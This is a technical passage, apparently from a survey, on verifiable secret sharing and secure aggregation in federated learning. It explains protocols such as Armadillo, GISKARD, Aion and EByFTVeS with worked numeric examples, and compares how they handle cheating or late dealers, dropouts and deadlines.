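One of the proofs shows that the shares lie on a single polynomial. With a threshold of two, the polynomial is a line, so for any three neighbouring points, the first value minus twice the second plus the third is zero. Client A's secret is 5 and its correct shares are 8, 0 and 3. Modulo 11, both 5 − 2 · 8 + 0 and 8 − 2 · 0 + 3 are zero. If the last share were 4, the second result would be 1 instead of zero.

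For longer lists, the client proves that one random combination of all such rules gives zero. It derives the random numbers by hashing its commitments, so it cannot pick them to suit bad shares. With a 253-bit modulus, inconsistent shares have practically no chance of passing. The proof also treats the secret as one more point, which ties the shares to the key that encrypted the gradient.

A second proof shows that the client encrypted its gradient correctly. The encryption consists of one equation for each entry of the gradient, and the client again proves a single random combination of these equations. Further proofs limit the size of the gradient, much as in ACORN, and the size of the errors, because large errors would spoil the decryption.

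None of these proofs shows what a decryptor received, because a client can commit to the right share but encrypt a different one. Suppose the threshold is two and client 3 does this to decryptor 2. Decryptor 1 adds the shares of all three clients, while decryptor 2 leaves out client 3's.

If the clients share their keys with the lines 7 + 3x, 20 + 5x and 4 + 2x, the two decryptors' totals are 41 and 43, and the server rebuilds 39. The sum of all three keys is 31, and the sum of the first two is 27. If the server decrypts all three gradients with 39, it gets 4 instead of 10.

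The decryptors must therefore agree on whom to exclude, and the server must be able to tell true complaints from false ones. To allow this, *Armadillo* uses a form of RSA encryption that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The complaining decryptor reveals the share it received, and the server re-encrypts it with that decryptor's public key.

Suppose the public key has modulus 33 and exponent 3. Client 3 sends the share 5 as 5³, which is 26 modulo 33. If the decryptor complains that it received a 5, the server encrypts 5 the same way, gets 26, and knows that client 3 sent that share. It then checks the 5 against client 3's commitment. If the decryptor falsely claims to have received a 6, the server gets 18 and rejects the complaint. Client 3 does not have to reply, so it cannot delay the round by staying silent.

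With all these checks, dishonest clients can influence the sum only by choosing their gradients within the permitted size. This holds as long as dishonest participants and dropouts together make up less than a third of the clients and less than a third of the decryptors.

The recommended committee is less tolerant than that. It has 512 decryptors because all 256 numbers of a key go into one polynomial, and rebuilding that polynomial takes many shares. By Ma and colleagues' formula, if 10% of the decryptors drop out, at most about 13% may cheat. Tolerating more would require a larger committee.

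The gradients' privacy depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, as well as on lattice problems, because the commitments to the shares use an elliptic curve and, like Feldman's, contain no extra random number. If the discoveries of late 2026 make discrete logarithms on such curves computable, a server that kept the commitments could recover the shares, the keys and then the gradients.

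### How much time fewer exchanges save

Ma and colleagues calculated how many exchanges ACORN-robust needs to finish with a probability of at least 90%. *Armadillo* always needs three.

| Clients | 1% malicious | 5% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 1,500 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

Adding exchanges to a protocol also makes each exchange slower. A protocol that can lose 10% of its clients in total can lose 3.3% in each of three exchanges but less than 1% in each of eleven, so with eleven the server has to wait longer each time for the slowest phones. In a simulated network with 1,000 clients, the server waited 4 seconds per exchange in *Armadillo* and 10 in ACORN-robust. The total wait was 12 seconds for *Armadillo* and 90 to 130 for ACORN-robust, depending on how many clients were malicious. Including computation, *Armadillo*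 was five to seven times as fast as ACORN-robust.

ACORN-robust had no implementation to compare with, so Ma and colleagues counted its operations and timed those. Clients in their protocol compute for one or two seconds longer than in ACORN-robust, but most can leave after the first exchange, while ACORN-robust needs all clients to stay throughout.

The measurements of client computation stop at gradients of 16,384 entries, which take a client about 18 seconds. Most of that time goes into proving that no entry is too large, which both systems require. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of entries, the proof alone would take about 15 minutes for a million entries, and the saving in waiting time would matter much less.

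Cheating adds little work for the decryptors. With 2,000 clients, each decryptor needs 2.4 seconds to decrypt its shares and a few thousandths of a second to check them all together. If that check fails, the decryptor splits the shares into smaller and smaller groups until it finds the bad ones. Producing evidence for a complaint takes about a thousandth of a second.

### When the server cheats too

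Like ACORN-robust, *Armadillo* assumes the server follows the protocol, although the server may collude with clients to learn gradients. Bell and colleagues say their privacy proof for ACORN-detect also covers a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues dispute that such a proof can work in the usual way.

The usual privacy proof uses a simulator that imitates honest clients without knowing their gradients. The simulator has to send masked gradients before it knows which clients will drop out, and so before it knows the correct sum. It later gets the right sum by changing the random oracle's outputs so that the clients' seeds produce different masks. If the clients have already committed to their masks and proved facts about them, the simulator can no longer change the masks. This objection puts ACORN-detect's privacy against a malicious server in doubt, but it is not an attack on the protocol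 and does not rule out other proofs or other private protocols.

Ma and colleagues' earlier system, *Flamingo*, protects privacy even if the server and some clients are malicious, as long as fewer than a third of the decryptors cheat or drop out. The decryptors compare signed lists of survivors, as all clients do in the 2017 protocol, and refuse to decrypt if too few lists match.

*Flamingo* guarantees a sum only when all parties follow the protocol, though some clients may drop out. It allows the committee to abort while creating its key, on the grounds that a server that misbehaves then gets no result. This reasoning holds for a server that wants the sum, but not for a client that wants to block it.

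*Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* (2024), from the French institute EURECOM, presents three protocols that all allow for malicious clients but make different assumptions about the server. FULLSA1 needs a server that follows the protocol, FULLSA2 protects the clients' gradients from a malicious server, and FULLSA3 allows for a server that is malicious in every respect.

The table below compares how protocols respond to a cheating dealer. It counts the exchanges needed for each sum, excluding one-time setup. The last column gives the fraction of clients that can cheat without preventing a correct sum.

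| Protocol | Year | What happens when a dealer cheats | Exchanges | Cheats tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues | 2017 | The sum may be noise | 5 | None |
| Sparse masking protocol | 2020 | The server notices a wrong secret but may be unable to correct it | 6 | None guaranteed |
| EIFFeL | 2021 | The server excludes the client | 4 | Fewer than a third |
| *Flamingo* | 2023 | The sum may be wrong or missing | 3 | None guaranteed |
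| ACORN-detect | 2023 | The server abandons the round | 7 | None |
| ACORN-robust | 2023 | The server excludes the client after a search | 9 to 13 in the comparison above | Up to a limit set in advance, at most about a third |
| *Armadillo* | 2025 | The server excludes the client | 3 | Fewer than a third, including dropouts |
| *TIERSECAGG* (edges as dealers) | 2026 | The server abandons the round, or excludes the edge if it uses the fallback | A fixed number | With the fallback, fewer than a quarter of the edges |

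## 2023 to 2026: Agreement among aggregators and the dealer who submits late

In *Armadillo*, one server decides which clients to include in the sum, and the decryptors work from its list. If several aggregators do this job together, they have to agree on the list. Suppose aggregator 1 adds up the shares of clients A, B and C, while aggregator 2 has not received C's share and adds up only those of A and B. Every share is valid, but the two totals are shares of different sums, so combining them gives a wrong result.

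The aggregators also have to agree on when the list of dealers closes. A dealer who can still join after the others have revealed their gradients can choose its own gradient based on theirs.

### Shares behind a ledger

Castro and Liskov's replicas process all requests in the same order, so each honest replica ends up with the same list of messages, which engineers now usually call a *ledger*. A dealer who publishes its commitments on a ledger cannot show different versions to different recipients. But an attacker who breaks into one replica can read all the data.

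Basu, Malkhi and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient verifiable secret sharing with share recovery in BFT protocols*, had the replicas store shares of private data instead, so an attacker has to break into more than a third of the replicas to read it. In an earlier version, *sAVSS* (Basu, Tomescu and colleagues, 2018), the public part of a client's request goes onto the ledger in the usual way, and the client sends shares of the private part directly to the replicas. A replica helps to order the request only once it holds a valid share, so by the time the request appears on the ledger, enough replicas hold shares to rebuild the private part.

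The client can wait for at most n − f confirmations, so some honest replicas may still lack a share when it leaves. Cachin and colleagues solve this with a polynomial in two variables, but the amount of data the dealer sends grows with the square of the number of replicas. Basu and colleagues instead have the client share a few extra random polynomials.

Suppose there are four replicas, one of which may be faulty, and client A has shared a secret using the line 5 + 3x modulo 11. Replica 3's share should be 3, but it has received nothing. Client A has also shared the random line 1 + 2x, whose value at 3 is 7. Replicas 1 and 2 each add their shares of the two lines and send replica 3 the totals, 0 and 5. These lie on the line 6 + 5x, whose value at 3 is 10. The other replicas also help replica 3 compute the 7, which it subtracts from 10 to get its share, 3. Replica 3 knows only that one point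 on the random line, so it learns nothing about the secret from the totals.

In larger groups, one random polynomial can serve f replicas, so four polynomials are always enough. If the recovered share does not match the commitments, the replica can prove to the others that the client cheated, who then expose the client's secret. In tests, storing secret-shared values instead of plain ones lowered the throughput of a replicated database by 30% to 50%.

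The replicas can also add up many clients' shares without contacting the clients, as secure aggregation requires. But a training round has to close, unlike a database, which can accept a new value at any time.

### A committee instead of a server

A group of banks could train a better fraud detector together, but banks compete, and one that ran the server could abuse its position. Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, therefore replace the server with the participants themselves. A round works like this:

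1. The participants choose a committee at random. It is large enough that most of its members are almost certainly honest.
2. Each participant computes its gradient, does as much of the further processing as it can on its own, and sends every committee member a verifiable share of the result.
3. The participant proves in zero knowledge that the result has the right form. The committee members check the proof on their shares.
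4. The committee computes the change to the model on the shares. Each member sends it to all participants, who accept the version that most members sent.

The participants need to agree only on who sits on the committee. A majority vote then settles the result, so they don't need a ledger.

The proof in the third step is simpler if every result of the right form could have come from some gradient. For example, if participants submit only the sign of each gradient entry, any list of signs fits some gradient, so a participant only has to prove that each value is 1 or −1. A dishonest participant gains nothing by inventing signs, because it could have invented a gradient with those signs instead.

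With 1,000 participants and a model of 100,000 parameters, aggregation in one version of the protocol took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. Participants must stay online throughout, and Franzese and colleagues admit that this is not always practical and discuss ways to relax the requirement. Each committee member receives a share from every participant, so its work grows with the number of participants.

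### A tree of committees

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) spreads this work over many small committees arranged in a tree. Each participant sends shares to one of the committees at the bottom, which adds them up and passes fresh shares of the total to the committee above. This repeats up to a single committee at the top.

The participants compute the median of each gradient entry instead of the average, because a few extreme values cannot move the median far. They find it by counting how many clients have an entry at or below a threshold. Suppose four honest clients hold the entries 2, 3, 4 and 5, a fifth client is dishonest, and entries can range from 0 to 8. The top committee announces the threshold 4, and each client shares a 1 if its entry is at most 4 and a 0 otherwise. The honest answers add up to 3, a majority of the five, so the median is at most 4. For the threshold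 2, the total is at most 2 even if the dishonest client answers 1, so the median is above 2. For the threshold 3, the honest answers add up to 2, so the dishonest client decides whether the result is at most 3 or above it. It can shift the result only among the middle honest values.

In the real protocol, the top committee adds noise to each count for differential privacy. The bottom committees also check that every answer b is 0 or 1 by computing b · (1 − b) on their shares and revealing only the product, which must be 0. If an answer fails the check, they replace it with 0. A dishonest client can use the noisy counts it has already seen to choose its next answer, but it can change each count by at most 1.

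The participants need Byzantine agreement only once, before training starts, to settle on a random string that everyone then uses to work out who belongs to which committee. During training, committee members use reliable broadcast only when somebody complains about a bad share. In experiments with up to a million participants, the busiest participant sent and received almost a thousand times less data than in the closest competing design.

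The guarantees require that fewer than a quarter of the participants are dishonest and that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. The second condition matters because the tree stays the same throughout training, so an attacker who could corrupt participants later would have time to target one committee. The shares do not depend on discrete logarithms, but the encrypted connections that carry them may.

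Touat and colleagues also assume a synchronous network, where an honest client's answer always arrives in time. On a real network, some honest clients would miss the deadline. A client that sends nothing valid counts as 0 at every threshold, which has the same effect as submitting the largest possible entry. Slow honest clients would therefore use up some of the protocol's tolerance for dishonest ones.

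### The dealer who waits

A ledger guarantees that everyone sees the same shares and commitments. *EByFTVeS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that still succeeds because the dealer chooses when to submit.

The attacked protocol has no server, and every participant is both client and aggregator. Each one trains on its own data, splits its gradient by Shamir's method, and posts Feldman's commitments and all the shares on the ledger. The participants check the shares, rebuild each other's gradients, and average them once they have at least n − f.

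A dishonest dealer can wait until the honest participants have posted their shares, then rebuild their gradients from the ledger like everyone else. It now knows which way the honest gradients point and what a similarity test will compare its own gradient with. It can then choose a harmful gradient that passes the test, commit to it, and deal consistent shares.

Feldman's check accepts these shares because they belong to one committed gradient. A commitment stops the dealer from changing its gradient afterward, but doesn't limit what the dealer can learn beforehand. In the verifiable coin flip, everyone has to commit before anyone reveals a bit. The protocol that Li and colleagues attack doesn't require this order, so one participant can commit after the others have in effect revealed their inputs. The cheating dealers of 1999, who could influence a jointly created key, also gained an advantage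 by deciding last.

The honest participants cannot easily catch the late dealer, since they cannot tell it from one with a slow connection.

### Closing the list

In Li and colleagues' remedy, dealers encrypt each share for its recipient before posting it. The participants check their own shares, add them up and post only the totals, so the ledger reveals the sum of the gradients but no single gradient.

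Second, the participants accept only submissions that they have agreed on within a set window in each round. Li and colleagues do this by adding a phase to Castro and Liskov's protocol. With four participants, of whom one may be dishonest, each participant collects three submissions and sends them to the primary as a bundle. The primary waits for three bundles and keeps every submission that appears in at least two of them. The participants then use the protocol's usual three phases to agree on this set, and submissions that arrive later do not count.

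Li and colleagues tested the attack and the remedy on every pairing of three networks and three image datasets. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the attack did the most damage.

| Network | No attack | Late dealer | Late dealer and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 63.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |
| ResNet | 70.5% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 66.5% | 68.8% |

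On MNIST's handwritten digits, no network's accuracy varied by more than 0.3 percentage points across the three settings. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the attack lowered ResNet's accuracy from 90.5% to 89.4%. It also slowed training. ResNet took 48 rounds to reach 89% under the attack, compared with 23 without it and 22 with the remedy.

### How much the attack adds

The protocol in these experiments fails to keep gradients secret even when no one cheats, because every participant can rebuild every gradient from the shares on the ledger. Encrypting the shares would by itself stop a dealer from reading the others' gradients. Li and colleagues tested encryption and the fixed window only together, so the results do not show how much of the recovery came from each. The window is useful even when the shares are encrypted, because without it a dealer could wait to submit until the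 participants had published the sum.

Li and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues' scheme as an example of this weakness. But in that scheme clients send their shares directly to the replicas and the shares never appear on the ledger, so a client who waits does not see what the others have stored.

The paper also gives two accounts of the attack. In the description of the strategy, the dealer submits late. In the conclusion, and in the proof that the remedy works, the dealer gives participants inconsistent shares, which the ledger in the attacked protocol already prevents. The proof argues that everyone receives identical shares, but that would not stop a late dealer who sends everyone the same shares. The fixed set of submissions stops that dealer, but the proof hardly discusses it.

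Li and colleagues measured modest damage from late submission. Under the usual checks, Choi and colleagues' adaptive attackers did far more damage on CIFAR-10 without seeing the honest gradients. The results are hard to compare because Li and colleagues do not state the number of participants or attackers when describing their experiment. Still, a dealer evidently does not need to submit last to do serious harm, and the remedy does not examine the content of gradients that arrive on time.

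The remedy also keeps the simple form of Feldman's commitments and applies it to gradients. Li and colleagues prove that the remedy is as private as the underlying sharing scheme, but these commitments do not hide values drawn from a small range, such as rounded gradient entries.

### Late gradients in the next round

A system can also continue training without the slow clients and use their gradients when they arrive. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The server can update the model with each gradient as it arrives, or wait until it has a batch. Secure aggregation works only with batches, because a sum of one gradient reveals that gradient to the server.

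*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) combines a deadline with batches of late gradients. It replaces the server with a small group of aggregators, fewer than a third of whom are dishonest. Before training starts, each client splits one secret key among the aggregators, using Feldman's commitments. Aggregators reject any share they find invalid, and the group runs Byzantine agreement on the list of valid clients.

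In each round, a client derives a single mask from its key and the round number. Liu and colleagues use a function whose outputs for several keys add up to its output for the sum of those keys, apart from a small error that rounding removes. A toy version that multiplies the key by 3, modulo 32, adds up in the same way but is far too simple to be secure.

| | Gradient | Key | Mask | Masked value |
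|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 3 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
| Client 2 | 5 | 20 | 28 | 1 |
| Client 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 |

The masked values add up to 7 modulo 32. Each aggregator adds its shares of the three keys, and together they rebuild only the sum of the keys, 31. The total mask is 3 · 31, which is 29 modulo 32. Subtracting 29 from 7 gives 10 modulo 32, the sum of the gradients.

Each aggregator sets a timer and lists the clients whose masked gradients arrive before it runs out. The aggregators then use a Byzantine agreement protocol again to settle on one list. If client 3 is late, they rebuild 27, the sum of the other two clients' keys, and use it to unmask the sum of those clients' gradients, 8. They never rebuild anything that belongs to client 3 alone, so its masked value, 14, reveals nothing when it arrives. In the 2017 protocol for phones, clients needed a second mask to protect late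 messages.

If enough late gradients arrive during the next round, the aggregators unmask their sum and add it to the new model with a reduced weight. Otherwise they leave the gradients masked and unused. Liu and colleagues require at least two late clients. This minimum is weak because, if only two are late and one works with an aggregator, that client can subtract its own gradient from the sum and learn the other client's.

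Reusing keys brings a similar risk. If two rounds differ only in client 3, someone who learns their key sums, 31 and 27, can subtract them to get client 3's key. Liu and colleagues therefore have clients draw lots to join non-overlapping groups. Alternatively, the aggregators can rebuild the total mask without revealing the sum of the keys, which takes slightly more work.

Sharing a key only once saves a lot of time. With 4,096 clients and gradients of 10,000 entries, an aggregator needed 75 milliseconds per round, compared with 42 seconds in *Flamingo*.

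*Aion* has an optional size check that weakens this protection. The aggregators measure the length of the masked gradient, instead of asking for a zero-knowledge proof, and reject it if it is too long. This works only if the masks are small. In some tests, Liu and colleagues limited them to a fifth of the largest entry in the previous round's combined gradient. A mask that small blurs a gradient but does not make it look like random noise. The check stopped attackers who greatly enlarged their gradients, even when half the clients were malicious, but like other size checks, it misses harmful gradients of normal size.

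### Waiting without a clock

Del Pozzo and colleagues allow messages between all parties to take any length of time, so a timer cannot tell slow clients from silent ones. They also avoid Byzantine agreement among the aggregators, which no deterministic protocol can guarantee in such a network.

The aggregators can do without agreement because a public rule puts each client in one group, and a single aggregator, the *coordinator*, decides which of the group's gradients to include. Each coordinator then combines its group's sum with those from other groups, but it waits for only n − f aggregators, so the coordinators may finish a round with slightly different models. Reshuffling the clients every round mixes the groups' contributions, which allows the models to still converge. Clients accept a new model only if enough aggregators have signed it to guarantee that at least one honest aggregator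 has checked it.

A coordinator must also know how long to wait for its group. After sending its masked gradient, each client sends a short signed message to all aggregators. With 1,000 clients, of whom up to 249 may crash, an aggregator can safely wait for 751 of these messages across all groups. The aggregators exchange lists of the clients they have heard from, so that no coordinator waits for clients that only the others have heard from. If a client has sent its short message, its gradient must be on the way, so the coordinator can wait for it. The coordinator then picks the clients it has included least often.

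Del Pozzo and colleagues tested the effect with 1,500 simulated clients, a single aggregator and no added noise. In one experiment, the fast half of the clients held only the digits 0 to 4 and the slow half only 5 to 9. When the aggregator used the first gradients to arrive, the model learned half the digits and reached about 50% accuracy. With the selection rule, it reached 98.0%. On CIFAR-5m, a harder dataset of small images resembling CIFAR-10's, the rule raised accuracy from about 45% to 72%.

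The rule's effect depended on how much of the data the slow clients held. When the slow half held 90% of the data, the rule cut the number of rounds needed to reach 95% accuracy on the digits from 158 to 24. When the slow half held only 10%, training was slightly faster without the rule.

The guarantee of equal treatment covers only the fastest n − 2c clients, where c is the number that may crash. With 1,000 clients and c = 249, it covers 502 and leaves out almost half. Del Pozzo and colleagues assume that the best model for any 502 clients is also the best for all 1,000. If a hospital with unusual patients is among the slowest participants, the assumption may fail.

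They also assume that clients never send harmful gradients, so they do not consider a client that delays on purpose to poison the model.

### Choosing a deadline

The table shows what the participants have to agree on in each system and what happens when a dealer stays silent.

| System | What participants agree on | If a dealer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | The order of all requests | Its value never reaches the ledger |
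| Franzese and colleagues | The committee | The main protocol assumes that everyone stays online |
| Touat and colleagues | A random string, once | The committee counts its answers as 0 |
| Li and colleagues | The submissions at each step of a round | The others continue once more than two thirds have submitted |
| Liu and colleagues | The client list and the model in every round | The aggregators leave it out, and a late gradient may count in the next round |
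| Del Pozzo and colleagues | Nothing, apart from public rules | The coordinator uses other clients in the group, or other groups' sums if too few remain |

How strict a deadline has to be depends on what clients can see before it. If they can read gradients as they arrive, every extra minute helps a dealer who waits, but a short deadline also shuts out slow honest clients. If the gradients stay hidden until the aggregators have fixed the list, a dealer learns nothing by submitting last, so the aggregators can allow more time, though this slows each round. A federation of ten hospitals can probably wait for its slowest member, but a keyboard app cannot wait for every phone.

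A short deadline can also increase an attacker's influence. Ten attackers among 100 clients supply a tenth of the gradients, but if 40 honest clients miss the deadline, the attackers supply a sixth. Li and colleagues allow for an adversary who can delay or delete messages, and such an adversary could make honest clients miss the deadline. Castro and Liskov raised the same objection in 1999 to systems that exclude slow computers.

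The problem is worse without a reliable time limit. If 33 of 100 participants may be dishonest, the others can wait for only 67 submissions, and almost half of those may come from dishonest participants.

*Aion* accepts late gradients in the next round, which recovers some of the slow clients' data without giving a late dealer much advantage. By then the dealer has seen the new model, but so has every other client computing a gradient for that round.
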